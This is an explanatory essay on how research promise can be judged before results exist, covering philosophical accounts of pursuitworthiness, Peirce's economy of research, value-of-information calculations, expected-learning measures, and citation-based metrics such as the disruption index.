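*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) argues that scientists can have reasons to pursue a theory other than the balance of evidence, and signs of promise may be reasons of this kind. One example is Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. When they began, around 1980, treatments based on the rival acid theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. The study was misleading, but nobody could have been expected to know that. Fleisher argues that Marshall and Warren were still rational by the standards of good inquiry, so they must have had reasons besides the balance of evidence.

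Fleisher calls such signs "inquisitive reasons", meaning reasons to think that working on a theory will help inquiry succeed. Unlike evidence, they need not make the theory more likely to be true. Being testable hardly supports a theory, since most testable theories are false, but a test advances inquiry whether the theory passes or fails. For instance, if bacteria cause ulcers, killing the bacteria should help patients, and doctors would have learned something even from a clear failure. A good analogy can also be an inquisitive reason, because it suggests new tests even if the theory behind it is false. Even an anomaly, which counts against a theory, can sometimes be a reason to work on it.

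But testable ideas are common. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" and are very costly to check. A funder can reject untestable proposals, but will usually still have far too many left.

Fleisher also has to exclude reasons that help inquiry in the wrong way. He imagines a scientist, Sammy, who works better when she eats sandwiches and must choose between two labs that study equally good theories, one of which is nearer a sandwich shop. Fleisher denies that the lab's location is an inquisitive reason, partly because it is too weak to be worth considering. Fischer replies that food and other practical arrangements could sometimes make a large difference to research, and would then count. Even then, they would make the lab more promising but not the theory. Grant reviewers face the same problem when they give one score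 to a proposal that combines an idea with a team and its equipment.

### What a field gives its neighbours

All these signs are meant for people choosing between theories. Governments also have to choose between fields, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a way to do so in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). A field's own scientists can answer his first two questions, whether the field is ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers are competent. He also asked about its technological, social and scientific merit, which he thought required a view from outside the field.

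Weinberg's most original proposal was to judge a field's scientific merit by how much it contributes to the sciences around it and helps explain what they study. He rated molecular biology highly by this standard. High-energy physics had extremely able researchers, but he thought few of its discoveries mattered to the rest of science. He looked outside a field to judge it because the people in it already believe it is worth pursuing, so a panel drawn only from them will seldom conclude otherwise.

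This standard comes closer than any of the philosophers' criteria to measuring fruitfulness as a funder would want, because scientists in neighbouring fields can say what they have used. It works less well for an untested idea, which nobody in those fields has used yet. Scientists there would have to say what they could do with the result if they had it, which is still a forecast, though a more concrete one than a forecast of the idea's general importance. The standard also penalises isolated fields such as pure mathematics, which can go for decades without being much use to anyone else.

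Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems. He compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle together. Each watches what the others have fitted and looks for a piece to add next. Nobody could direct this from above, because nobody knows which step will become possible next. Polanyi recalled that when he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme in January 1945, someone asked them what practical use the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bombs exploded a few months later.

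Polanyi's argument is strongest against planners who pick particular problems for scientists to solve. It is less helpful to a government dividing money between molecular biology and high-energy physics, since scientists in both fields will find plenty of problems to work on. However, Polanyi thought scientists could maintain common standards across all of science, because each can judge work in neighboring fields, where scientists can in turn judge work in the fields next to theirs. He and Weinberg both relied on judges from nearby fields, but Polanyi trusted scientists to settle the matter among themselves, while Weinberg wanted explicit criteria for public debate.

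### Judging the question itself

DiMarco and Khalifa (2021), in *Sins of Inquiry*, treat research as a practice of asking and answering questions, and hold that people can criticise research that breaks the norms of that practice. In Fischer's account, these norms are either obligations for some scientists with the right capability to pursue a question that has a certain feature, or prohibitions on any scientist pursuing a question that has a certain defect. During a pandemic, for example, scientists able to work on a vaccine would be open to criticism if none of them did so. An experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily is also open to criticism.

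This approach has the advantage of judging questions directly and taking account of who could answer them. But Fischer doubts that norms of this kind can settle many choices. A scientist could help in a pandemic in many ways, and a general obligation to help doesn't select one. More specific norms would conflict more often, as when the only way to develop a vaccine involves harming animals. DiMarco and Khalifa allow stronger considerations to override a norm, but most proposals have both attractive features and defects, so a funder would often need further norms to decide which considerations are stronger.

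Even when nobody can yet answer a question, it may be worth the cost of training people or building an instrument to answer it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) complain in *Rationally warranted promise* that most accounts of pursuit avoid discussing costs and how to weigh them against benefits.

A question's wording can also limit what researchers learn. The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd criticised evolutionary psychologists in 2015 for asking, "What is the function of this trait?" This assumes that the trait has a function, so researchers whose first explanation fails tend to look for another function and may overlook the possibility that the trait is a by-product. Lloyd preferred to ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait, since that allows both kinds of answer. A reviewer can check for this problem before research begins by listing the plausible answers and seeing whether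 the question rules any out. This can identify a badly framed question, but many well-framed questions still produce no useful results.

### Shaw's sceptical argument

Jamie Shaw doubts that any of these signs help with much of basic science. In a 2022 paper he defended what he calls the "Equivalence Principle", the idea that we can treat all research proposals "as equally viable forerunners of success". Where the principle holds, choosing between proposals is a matter of taste.

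Shaw applies the principle only to what he calls "luxury science", which has no deadline set by practical or moral needs. One example is the attempt to test for Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes should give off. He exempts "urgent science", which does have such a deadline, as in the search for a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus. His evidence comes from the studies suggesting that review scores have some ability to predict success within about five years and none beyond. Urgent research has to succeed within that period, while the benefits of basic research often come much later.

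Fischer's reply is mainly about deadlines. There can be a purely scientific reason to want a result sooner, because a project that takes too long may attract nobody, and then its results will never arrive. Particle physicists worry that if nothing follows the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiment to train on and the field will lose skills it cannot easily recover. Shaw assumes that no such reason exists and that scientists in basic research hurry only for promotion and prestige. Fischer grants that basic research is harder to predict, which he attributes to its lack of a clearly stated need. Such a need would let people define a project and check its progress in steps.

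Fischer seems right that basic research has deadlines of its own. This means physicists need some way to choose, but it doesn't show that they have one, so Shaw could accept the point about colliders and keep his principle. A better objection is that Shaw's evidence concerns reviewers' opinions. If their scores don't predict success after ten years, the proposals may have been equally promising, or the reviewers may have looked at the wrong things. The difference hardly matters to a funder who has only those scores. But some more specific sign might predict success better, and researchers could find out only if judges could score that sign consistently.

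### Which signs could two judges score?

In Mao's study of astronomy questions, two people working independently could barely agree on what later papers had done with a question, even though they had the papers to read. Judges of an untested idea have less evidence, so to agree they would need narrow questions with answers they can check.

Two judges could probably score testability if applicants had to name a result that would count against their idea, the instrument that could produce it, and the date by which they would have it. The judges could also check whether a rival theory already explains a given observation, as geologists could have done with the earthworms. They could take a list of a theory's known problems and mark which ones the applicants have a definite plan to investigate. If the idea relies on an analogy, they could check whether scientists have a well-tested theory of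 the familiar system and whether the applicants have named a counterpart for each of its parts. Weinberg's standard would require judges from neighbouring fields, who could each name a specific problem that the result would help them solve.

Other signs are too vague to use until they are defined much more precisely. Judges have no common scale for how open-ended an analogy is, how unified a theory's core is or how powerful an instrument is. "Significant" and "interesting" are worse, because applying them requires the same judgement that the signs were meant to support. Haufe thinks experts can recognise a good analogy almost at once. Asking several experts separately could test this, but he gives no rule to follow if they disagree.

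Scoring the narrow questions would not have ended the dispute over continental drift. Two geologists in 1925 could have agreed that the land bridges were impossible, that the fossils still needed explaining and that Wegener's forces were too weak. One might have concluded that geologists should look for a stronger force next, and the other that no such force existed.

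## Can the value of a question be calculated before its answer is known?

A funder still has to weigh the signs of promise against one another and against the cost of the research. Charles Sanders Peirce, a government scientist as well as a philosopher, thought this was partly a problem in economics.

### Peirce's economy of research

In 1879 Peirce published a short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", about how to divide money among several problems when more spending buys a more exact result. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), he proposed dividing it so that a little more money would do the same amount of good on every problem. Otherwise a scientist could gain by moving money from one problem to another. Economists now call this equalising marginal utility, and they had begun to use the idea less than ten years before the Note. Wible (1994),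 in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, sees a case for calling the Note the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

Peirce explained the reasoning more plainly in *§23. Economy of Research* (reproduced on textlog.de, 2004). As scientists learn more about a subject, further information tends to be worth less and cost more. Past a certain point the research isn't worth continuing, and on some subjects it may not be worth starting.

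He also proposed that fruitful knowledge, meaning knowledge that leads to other knowledge, is worth more in proportion to the trouble it saves in getting the rest. Suppose a new test would save 5 units of money on each of 20 studies that scientists already plan to do. The test is then worth at least 100 units, and someone could estimate this before inventing it. But the method covers only knowledge that people already want. The structure of DNA was valuable largely because it led to research that nobody had planned.

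Fischer reports an argument by Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer that Peirce's theory was about collecting data, not choosing hypotheses. If they are right, it is easier to see why he thought the value of research could be calculated. A surveyor knows roughly what another decimal place will cost and how it will be useful, but nobody knows this about a new theory. Peirce also assumed that investigators want the truth, and said the economics are different for those who want personal distinction.

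### Expected gain minus cost

Philosophers have since applied Peirce's idea to theories and experiments. In the version that Fischer gives, which draws on work by Rune Nyrup from 2015, the pursuitworthiness of a project is its expected epistemic gain minus its cost. To find the expected gain, a scientist lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

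expected gain = *p*₁ × *gain*₁ + *p*₂ × *gain*₂ + …

For example, if an experiment has a 20% chance of a result worth 50 and an 80% chance of one worth 5, its expected gain is 10 + 4 = 14. The experiment is worth doing if it costs less than 14, although there may be a better use of the money.

Fischer doubts that anyone can do this calculation for most basic research. The scientist would have to know every possible outcome and its probability, and would have to express knowledge and money in the same unit. Some comparisons are still possible without numbers. If two projects have the same expected gain, the cheaper one is better, and if they cost the same, the one with the larger expected gain is better. But usually the project with the larger expected gain also costs more, and then the formula doesn't help without numbers.

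*Rationally warranted promise* accepts that the weighing will seldom be numerical. It proposes that competent scientists judge how far an idea is likely to develop virtues such as explanatory power, and weigh these virtues consistently with their judgements about other, clearer cases. This would catch a reviewer who favours simplicity in one proposal and ignores it in the next, but not one who is consistently wrong. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that those who discuss pursuitworthiness most want to know how people arrive at the numbers.

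The expected value of a question sometimes hardly depends on how likely each answer is. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists were not sure that it existed. But they had strong theoretical reasons to think the collider would find something else new if it didn't, because otherwise a core principle of quantum mechanics would fail. Either result would be a major advance, so the expected gain was high whatever probability a physicist gave to the Higgs. Few fields have theories strong enough to support such a prediction, but a reviewer in any field can ask applicants what they would learn from each plausible result, including the one they don't want.

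### The value of information

When research is meant to inform a particular decision, people can estimate its value by how much it is likely to improve that decision, without having to value the knowledge itself. The expected improvement from learning something before deciding is called the value of information.

Decision theorists distinguish two versions. The expected value of perfect information is the improvement from learning the answer for certain. The expected value of sample information is the improvement from a particular study, which may be wrong. If *d* stands for the available choices, *θ* for the unknown facts and *y* for the study's result, then:

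perfect information = E[max over *d* of *U*(*d*, *θ*)] − max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

sample information = E[max over *d* of E(*U*(*d*, *θ*) | *y*)] − max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

Here *U* is how good the consequences are, and E is the average over everything still unknown. The last term in both lines is the value of making the best choice now.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two ways of making an AI system safe. A new method is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the developer thinks it has a 60% chance of working. A fallback is worth 50 for certain. The developer would choose the new method now, since its expected value is 60.

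If the developer could learn for certain whether the method works, there would be a 60% chance of using it and getting 100, and a 40% chance of using the fallback and getting 50. The expected value would be 60 + 20 = 80, which is 20 more than without this information. No study of the question can be worth more than 20 to this decision.

Now suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the method works. The probability of a favourable result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. This result would raise the method's chance of working to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 86%, so the developer would use the method. The probability of an unfavourable result is 0.44. This result would lower the method's chance of working to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 27%, so the developer would use the fallback. The expected value is 0.48 × 100 + 0.44 × 50 = 70, so the study adds 10.

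If the developer starts out 90% confident that the method will work, the method is worth 90 and perfect information adds only 5. The same study now adds nothing, because even after an unfavourable result the method would have a 69% chance of working and an expected value of 69, so the developer would still use it.

| How often the study is right | Value added if the method has a 60% chance | Value added if it has a 90% chance |
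|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 15 | 0 |
| 95% | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 5 |

The value of the study therefore depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence, which may be mistaken. An overconfident developer will see no point in a study that might correct the mistake. Two people who disagree about whether a method works will also disagree about whether to study it, and the formula doesn't show which of them is right.

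Valuing studies one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose the confident developer could run two such studies with independent errors. If both are unfavourable, the method's chance of working falls to 36%, and the developer switches to the fallback. Together the studies add 1.4, although either alone adds nothing. Peirce had noticed that some information is useful only in combination. A funder who rejected each study because it couldn't change the decision by itself would miss their combined value.

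### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence correctly states what that evidence supports.

The proof compares choosing now with choosing after seeing a result *e*:

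max over *d* of Σ P(*e*) × E(*U* | *d*, *e*) ≤ Σ P(*e*) × max over *d* of E(*U* | *d*, *e*)

The left side is the expected value if the person makes the same choice whatever the result, and the right side is the expected value if they make the best choice for each result. They cannot expect to do worse by knowing the result, because they could still make the same choice every time. They can expect to do better if some result would make another choice strictly better. In the first version of the example, the left side is 60 and the right side is 70.

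Good assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility and revise their probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard rule. Under this rule, someone who learns a piece of evidence adopts the probabilities they had previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to people who are not certain what they have observed. This is closer to ordinary research, where a scientist may finish an experiment only fairly sure of what it showed.

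Collecting the evidence must also require no resources and must not change the facts on which the choice depends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Some research breaks the last condition. For example, a published study of a security flaw can make the flaw more dangerous by showing attackers where to look.

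Good's result is also about expectations, so looking at evidence can still lead to a worse outcome. In the example, there is a 12% chance that the method works but the study is unfavourable, in which case the developer gets 50 instead of 100. The theorem gives a reason to look at evidence that is already available, but much less reason to fund research, because research is never free.

### Setting priorities in health research

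Health researchers have developed these calculations in detail. They calculate each treatment's "net benefit" by converting the improvement in health into money at an agreed rate and subtracting the cost. They then build a model of how patients fare under each treatment and run it many times with different plausible values for the survival rates, costs and other uncertain quantities. The results show how often the treatment that looks best now would be the wrong choice, and how much net benefit would be lost.

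The expected value of perfect information is the most that research could be worth to a decision. A trial that costs more than this isn't worth doing for that decision, so there is no need to calculate the trial's value in detail. Researchers can also calculate the value of removing uncertainty about only some quantities, such as side effects, and rank topics by the result. To judge a specific trial, they calculate the expected value of sample information.

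These methods usually treat patients as if they were all alike. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath, 2026) therefore compares research that improves estimates of how well treatments work on average with research that looks for markers showing which treatment suits which patient. In its illustrative model, with three treatment options, research into differences between patients had the greatest value. Not every difference seemed worth studying, however, because there was little to gain from choosing treatments according to whether a patient would enter the model's sicker state.

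Each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody observes how the same patient would have done on another. Suppose half of patients score 20 and half score 10 on either of two treatments. Matching patients to treatments gains nothing if the same patients do well on both, but perfect matching would raise the average from 15 to 20 if those who do well on one do badly on the other. A trial that gave each patient one treatment would produce the same data in both cases. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation under a range of assumptions, but the order of priorities can then depend on an assumption that nobody can check against the data.

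Even with good numbers, this calculation measures a question's importance for a decision, not its fruitfulness. The model includes only a fixed list of treatments, so if a trial led doctors to think of a better one, the calculation would not include that benefit.

### Measuring how much a study would change beliefs

Much research is not meant to inform any particular decision. Mikhaeil and Green (2025), in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, propose to measure instead how far a study moves a research community's beliefs. They represent a belief about some quantity as a curve, which is higher over the values that people find more likely. The "Wasserstein-2 distance" measures how far one would have to move the area under the old curve to turn it into the new one. For bell-shaped curves the formula is simple:

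learning = √[(change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)²]

Mikhaeil and Green apply this score to four experiments on whether lawn signs win votes in American elections. Campaign experts had been sceptical but unsure, so the calculation starts with a mean effect of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first experiment moved the mean to 2.2 and cut the standard deviation to 1.6, which gives a score of 4.0. The next three scored 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3.

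A study can score highly without a surprising result. One that leaves the best estimate at zero but cuts the standard deviation from 10 to 1 scores about 9, the same as one that moves the estimate from zero to 5 and cuts the standard deviation to 2.5. Scoring studies this way is better than rewarding only statistically significant results. But the score depends heavily on which study comes first. The third lawn-sign experiment was the most precise of the four, and by the same formula it would have scored about 4.5 had it come first.

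To score a study in advance, a funder uses present beliefs to simulate the data the study might produce, works out how far each set of data would move those beliefs, and takes the average as the expected learning. Under the simplest assumptions, this average is at most about 1.4 times the standard deviation of present beliefs, however large the study. A community that is confident but wrong will therefore expect to learn very little, even from a study that would reveal its error.

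Mikhaeil and Green deal with this by letting the funder give some weight to a "pioneer" who disagrees with the consensus. In their example, the consensus is that an effect is about 3, with a standard deviation of 1, while the pioneer expects no effect. If the funder gives the pioneer's view a lot of weight, even a small pilot study can have high expected learning. The score then depends largely on the funder's opinion of the pioneer. An applicant could also gain by exaggerating how far the consensus is from the truth.

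A study can have positive expected learning even when its value of information is zero. In the example where the developer is 90% confident, the study would move that confidence to 97% or 69%, but the developer would make the same choice either way. The learning may still be worth counting when judging fruitfulness, because a second study might build on it. However, expected learning does not distinguish learning the truth from being misled. The misleading 1954 study of stomach bacteria would have scored well on this measure if it changed many doctors' minds.

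### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Fischer distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about an experiment. "Outcome uncertainty" is not knowing which possible result will occur, which the formulas above represent with probabilities. "Modal uncertainty" is not knowing which results are possible. "Value uncertainty" is not knowing how much a result will be worth.

Modal uncertainty is a problem because some of the best results were outcomes nobody had listed in advance. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of a background noise in their radio antenna. The noise was cosmic background radiation, which became highly valuable evidence for cosmologists. A planner can add "something unexpected" to the list of possible outcomes, but would then have to guess both its probability and its value.

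Fischer suggests favouring experiments that can detect many different things. Astronomers discovered pulsars in 1967 because their radio telescope had unusually fast recorders. By contrast, the muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, measured a single constant with unprecedented precision and had no other purpose. Such an experiment may well be worth its cost. But a funder who counts only outcomes listed in advance will tend to favour narrow experiments, because much of a broad experiment's value comes from outcomes nobody listed.

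Even when a result is expected, its value remains uncertain. The discovery of the Higgs boson was a great achievement, but it disappointed many physicists because it gave no hint of anything beyond their existing theory. Research can also change the standards by which people judge it, as Galileo's did. Fischer compares this to becoming a parent, which can change what a person cares about and therefore how they judge the decision to have a child.

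Szymon Miłkoś has suggested that scientists write down and share their private views of what is worth pursuing, so that others can examine them. People could later compare these records with what happened to see whether such forecasts are accurate, but the practice would not make a result's value any easier to foresee.

The formula also values projects by their results, although some projects are useful mainly as equipment. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, points out that one facility, such as a collider, can serve several research questions and give rise to new ones. Scoring each question separately would either assign the collider's full cost to the first question or ignore that cost. Vijay and Arrabito make a similar criticism using genome databases, which may prove useful only years later, when researchers combine the data or find an unforeseen use for it.

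### Scoring the questions an answer would open

Some designers of AI research systems have tried to include new questions in the calculation. *JANUS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves machine-learning programs by proposing changes, running experiments and building on the results. Experiments are slow and expensive, so a language model first ranks the proposals by three criteria. "Value improvement" is the expected immediate gain in performance. "Information gain" is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which direction to pursue next. "Exploration utility" is the value of the follow-up work an experiment would make possible.

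Liu and colleagues define an experiment's exploration utility as the expected difference between two estimates. The first is how much improvement the follow-up proposals that would be available anyway could bring within the remaining budget. The second also includes the proposals that the experiment's results would make possible. This is close to a definition of fruitfulness. As any such measure must, it excludes follow-up work that researchers could have done anyway and work that the remaining budget would not cover.

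The system does not calculate this quantity. The language model compares proposals in pairs and judges which is better on each criterion, and a statistical method turns these preferences into scores between 0 and 1. The model uses the formal definition as a guide to what to look for, much as a reviewer uses a funder's guidelines.

On 30 machine-learning tasks, the system scored 46.9 out of 100, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 44.8 with the same underlying model. On three further tasks, the system did worse when Liu and colleagues made it consider either mainly immediate improvement or mainly exploration. This is some evidence that follow-up value is worth considering alongside immediate gains. It doesn't show that the exploration utility scores are accurate, because a rough preference for variety might have helped just as much.

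The setting is also unusually favourable. Every experiment aims to raise one performance score, so a follow-up's value is measured in the same unit as the original's. The system records which proposal led to which, and within hours it can compare its earlier judgements with the results. Scientists usually have neither a common unit nor such a record, and their follow-up work may take decades.

To do the same for an ordinary research question, someone would have to estimate which further questions its answer would open, how likely it is to open them, what answering them would be worth after costs, and whether other people would have reached them anyway. Suppose the study that could not change the confident developer's choice has a 10% chance of revealing a new way for safety methods to fail, follow-up research on this would be worth 30 after costs, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else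 would find it. The study is then worth 0.1 × 30 × 0.5 = 1.5. But if the first two guesses could each be three times too high or three times too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 13.5. The study could therefore be hardly worth doing, or worth more than the same study was to the developer who was unsure. The follow-up research may also open further questions, whose value would have to be guessed in the same way.

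Errors this large make it unwise to rank proposals by such totals. A funder could instead estimate only the first step, and ask applicants which planned studies would become cheaper if their question were answered and which new ones would become possible. Peirce's method gives a figure for the planned studies that other researchers can check, since they know what their own work costs. Applicants could at least name each new study and someone who would want to do it.

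## What do citations and other counts of later work measure?

Applicants can only guess which new studies their research will make possible. After publication, later papers give some evidence of this, because they cite the work they draw on. Databases have collected these citations for decades, so counting the papers that cite a result is the easiest way to measure its follow-on work.

### What a citation records

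A citation shows only that one paper lists another in its references. Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019), in *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, describe two accounts of why scientists cite each other's work. Robert Merton thought they do it to acknowledge colleagues whose results they have used. Social constructivists such as Bruno Latour see scientific writing partly as rhetoric, in which case a citation may have little to do with the content of the cited paper.

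Both accounts are partly right. Traag (2022) notes in *Citation models and research evaluation* that some citations are perfunctory, a few are critical, and scientists keep citing some papers after their retraction. But he also reports that Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that highly cited papers were more likely than others to have influenced the work that cites them. A high count is therefore some evidence of a paper's influence, but it doesn't measure how much of the later work depended on that paper.

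Citations also miss many uses of research. Economists use the Nash equilibrium without citing John Nash's papers, because the idea has become common knowledge. The mathematician David Bessis never wrote up what he considers his best theorem. He recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he added it as an informal remark to the last slide of his last invited conference talk, so anyone who used it would have had no paper to cite. A doctor who changes a treatment after reading a study leaves no citation. Abramo and colleagues therefore say that citations measure "scholarly impact", which is only part of what a funder usually wants.

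### Comparing fields and years

Raw counts are unfair to some fields and to recent work. Biologists write more papers than mathematicians and give longer lists of references, so a biology paper tends to collect more citations. An older paper has also had more time to collect them. Analysts usually correct for both by dividing:

normalised citations = citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

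For example, a mathematics paper with 12 citations scores 3 if the average for its field and year is 4, while a biology paper with 60 citations scores 1.5 if its average is 40.

In 2008 Filippo Radicchi and colleagues found that after this correction the spread of scores looked much the same in every field they studied. It was close to a lognormal curve, with most papers scoring low and a few scoring very high. With the spread that Traag gives, the typical paper gets about half its field's average, and a paper needs more than seven times the average to reach the top 1%. A single highly cited paper can therefore dominate a small research group's average. Ludo Waltman and colleagues later showed that the correction leaves some differences between fields.

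The score also depends on how fields are defined. Suppose a paper on AI alignment has 20 citations. If the average machine-learning paper of that year has 20 and the average philosophy paper has 4, it scores 1 as a machine-learning paper and 5 as a philosophy paper. This is a problem for young or mixed fields, because the databases often have no category for them.

Scientists mostly cite recent papers, partly because there are more of them to cite, as Maurice Line pointed out in 1970. The ages of cited papers therefore make research seem to go out of date faster than it does. If the literature grows by 5% a year and half of all references are to papers less than seven years old, the usefulness of a paper halves about every 14 years rather than every seven.

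### Forecasting a paper's citations

Funders can't wait decades for a final count, so researchers have tried to forecast it from the first few years. Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási proposed the best-known model in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013). They assumed that some papers have more appeal than others, that papers with many citations attract more because people find them through reference lists, and that interest in every paper eventually fades. The expected number of citations *t* years after publication is then:

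*c*(*t*) = *m* × [exp(*λ* × Φ((ln *t* − *μ*) / *σ*)) − 1]

Here *m* is the same for every paper. It stands for the average length of a reference list, which they set at 30. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The other three quantities are specific to the paper:

- *λ*, the "relative fitness", is how much the paper appeals to other scientists compared with its competitors.
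- *μ*, the "immediacy", determines how soon its citations peak.
- *σ*, the "longevity", determines how slowly interest fades.

After a long time Φ is close to 1, so the total approaches *m* × (exp(*λ*) − 1), which doesn't depend on immediacy or longevity. A paper with a fitness of 1 eventually gets about 52 citations, and one with a fitness of 2 gets about 192.

The formula fits the past citations of many papers well, but forecasting is much harder. Suppose two papers each have 52 citations after five years. The first has a fitness of 2 and is halfway up its curve, so it will end with 192. The second has a fitness of 4 and is only a quarter of the way up, so it will end with about 1,600. Their yearly counts would differ over those five years, but the counts are small and partly accidental, so someone fitting the formula could easily mistake one paper for the other.

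Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks made this sort of criticism in 2014, when they found that the model forecast less accurately than a naive prediction that a paper's citation total would not change after its first few years. Wang, Song and Barabási replied that the problem was overfitting, or following the accidents of the early data too closely. An analyst can reduce overfitting by starting from typical values of the three quantities and departing from them only when the data are strong. This is sensible, but it pulls every forecast towards that of an ordinary paper, so it works worst for unusually fruitful papers, which a funder may most want to find.

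Such forecasts can also seem more accurate than they are, because a paper's total after 15 years includes its total after ten. The two totals will be correlated even if new citations arrive at random. Orion Penner and colleagues showed that the correlation in that case is √(*t* / (*t* + Δ*t*)), where *t* is the number of years already counted and Δ*t* is the number of years ahead. For ten years and five more, it is 0.82. A fair test would measure how well a forecast predicts only the new citations.

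The same problem affects a comparison with expert judgement. Abramo and colleagues used publications that Italian universities and institutes had submitted to a national assessment covering 2001 to 2003, in which reviewers had marked each one on a four-point scale. In every discipline examined, early citations predicted long-term citations better than the reviewers' marks did. Some of the correlation between early and long-term citations is automatic if the long-term total includes the early ones. The reviewers had also been judging quality against international standards, not forecasting citations. The study is good evidence that early citations are an easy way to predict later ones, but much weaker evidence that they are better than experts at finding valuable research.

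### Late recognition and novelty

Some papers are hardly cited for decades and then cited a great deal. Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and Flammini (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured this for 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. They measured how far the paper's citations fell below the line each year, divided that gap by the year's citations if there were any, and added up the results. A paper with no citations for 20 years and then 40 in its best year scores 380, while one whose citations rise steadily to the same peak scores 0.

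Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, because the scores vary continuously. An extreme example of a sleeping beauty is a 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on how to make graphite oxide. It became popular about half a century later, when physicists and chemists were looking for ways to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Nobody could have predicted this from its citations in the 1960s, because its later value depended on a discovery that others had not yet made.

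Novel research seems especially likely to gain citations slowly at first. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave it a higher score the less those journals had in common. Highly novel papers varied more than other papers in how often they were cited. They were more likely to be in the top 1% of their field by citations over 15 years, but not over the first three. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. They led more often to other highly cited work and attracted more citations from distant fields.

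This is a serious problem for anyone who judges research by its first three years, as many hiring committees do. But citing a new pair of journals together is only a rough sign of a new idea. A biologist could create a new pair by citing an unusual statistics manual, and Hilbert's proof about invariants could have been just as original with a conventional reference list.

### The disruption index

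A plain count also doesn't distinguish a paper that replaces earlier work from one that adds to it. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017, tries to do this by checking what else the later papers cite:

disruption = (papers citing only the focal paper − papers citing it and its references) ÷ all papers citing either

Suppose six later papers cite the focal paper (the one being assessed) but none of its references, two cite both, and four cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.33. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score suggests that later researchers no longer feel they need to go back to the earlier work.

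The index depends on much besides the paper's content. If another 12 papers cite only its references, perhaps because the field has grown, the score falls to 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17, even though use of the focal paper hasn't changed. The index also doesn't measure the amount of follow-on work. A paper with 6,000, 2,000 and 4,000 papers in the three groups also scores 0.33, despite having a thousand times as much of it. And if a database is missing a paper's reference list, a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1.

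This last problem is central to a dispute about whether science is slowing down. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the five years after each appeared. Between 1945 and 2010, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences.

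Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, objected that many of the older documents had no recorded references. Suppose 30% of early papers score 1 because their references are missing, and the rest average 0.03. The average for all early papers is then 0.32. If only 2% of later papers have missing references, the average falls to 0.05, even though the research has not changed. Holst and colleagues found that the decline largely disappeared once they accounted for missing references. In a 2025 reply, Park, Leahey and Funk argued that a statistically significant decline remained even with their critics' data and preferred method, and that the critics' database had more missing references than the original one.

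Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate objection in 2024. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the focal paper by chance, which lowers the score. Some decline may well be real, but the figures from 2023 are a poor estimate of its size because they also reflect two known causes that have nothing to do with originality. Even a real decline in the average would not show that research had become less fruitful, since filling in the details of an existing theory can produce a great deal of further work.

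Some researchers combine several measures because single measures have weaknesses. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score papers in six disciplines from 0 to 100 to test how well AI models can judge them. Citations make up 29.5% of the score, the journal's prestige 15.3%, the size and international spread of the team 10.1%, and disruptiveness 8.9%. Three other measures, based on the paper's topics, wording and references, account for the rest. One physics paper from 1998 scored 79 for disruptiveness but only 46 overall, partly because it scored 14 for its team.

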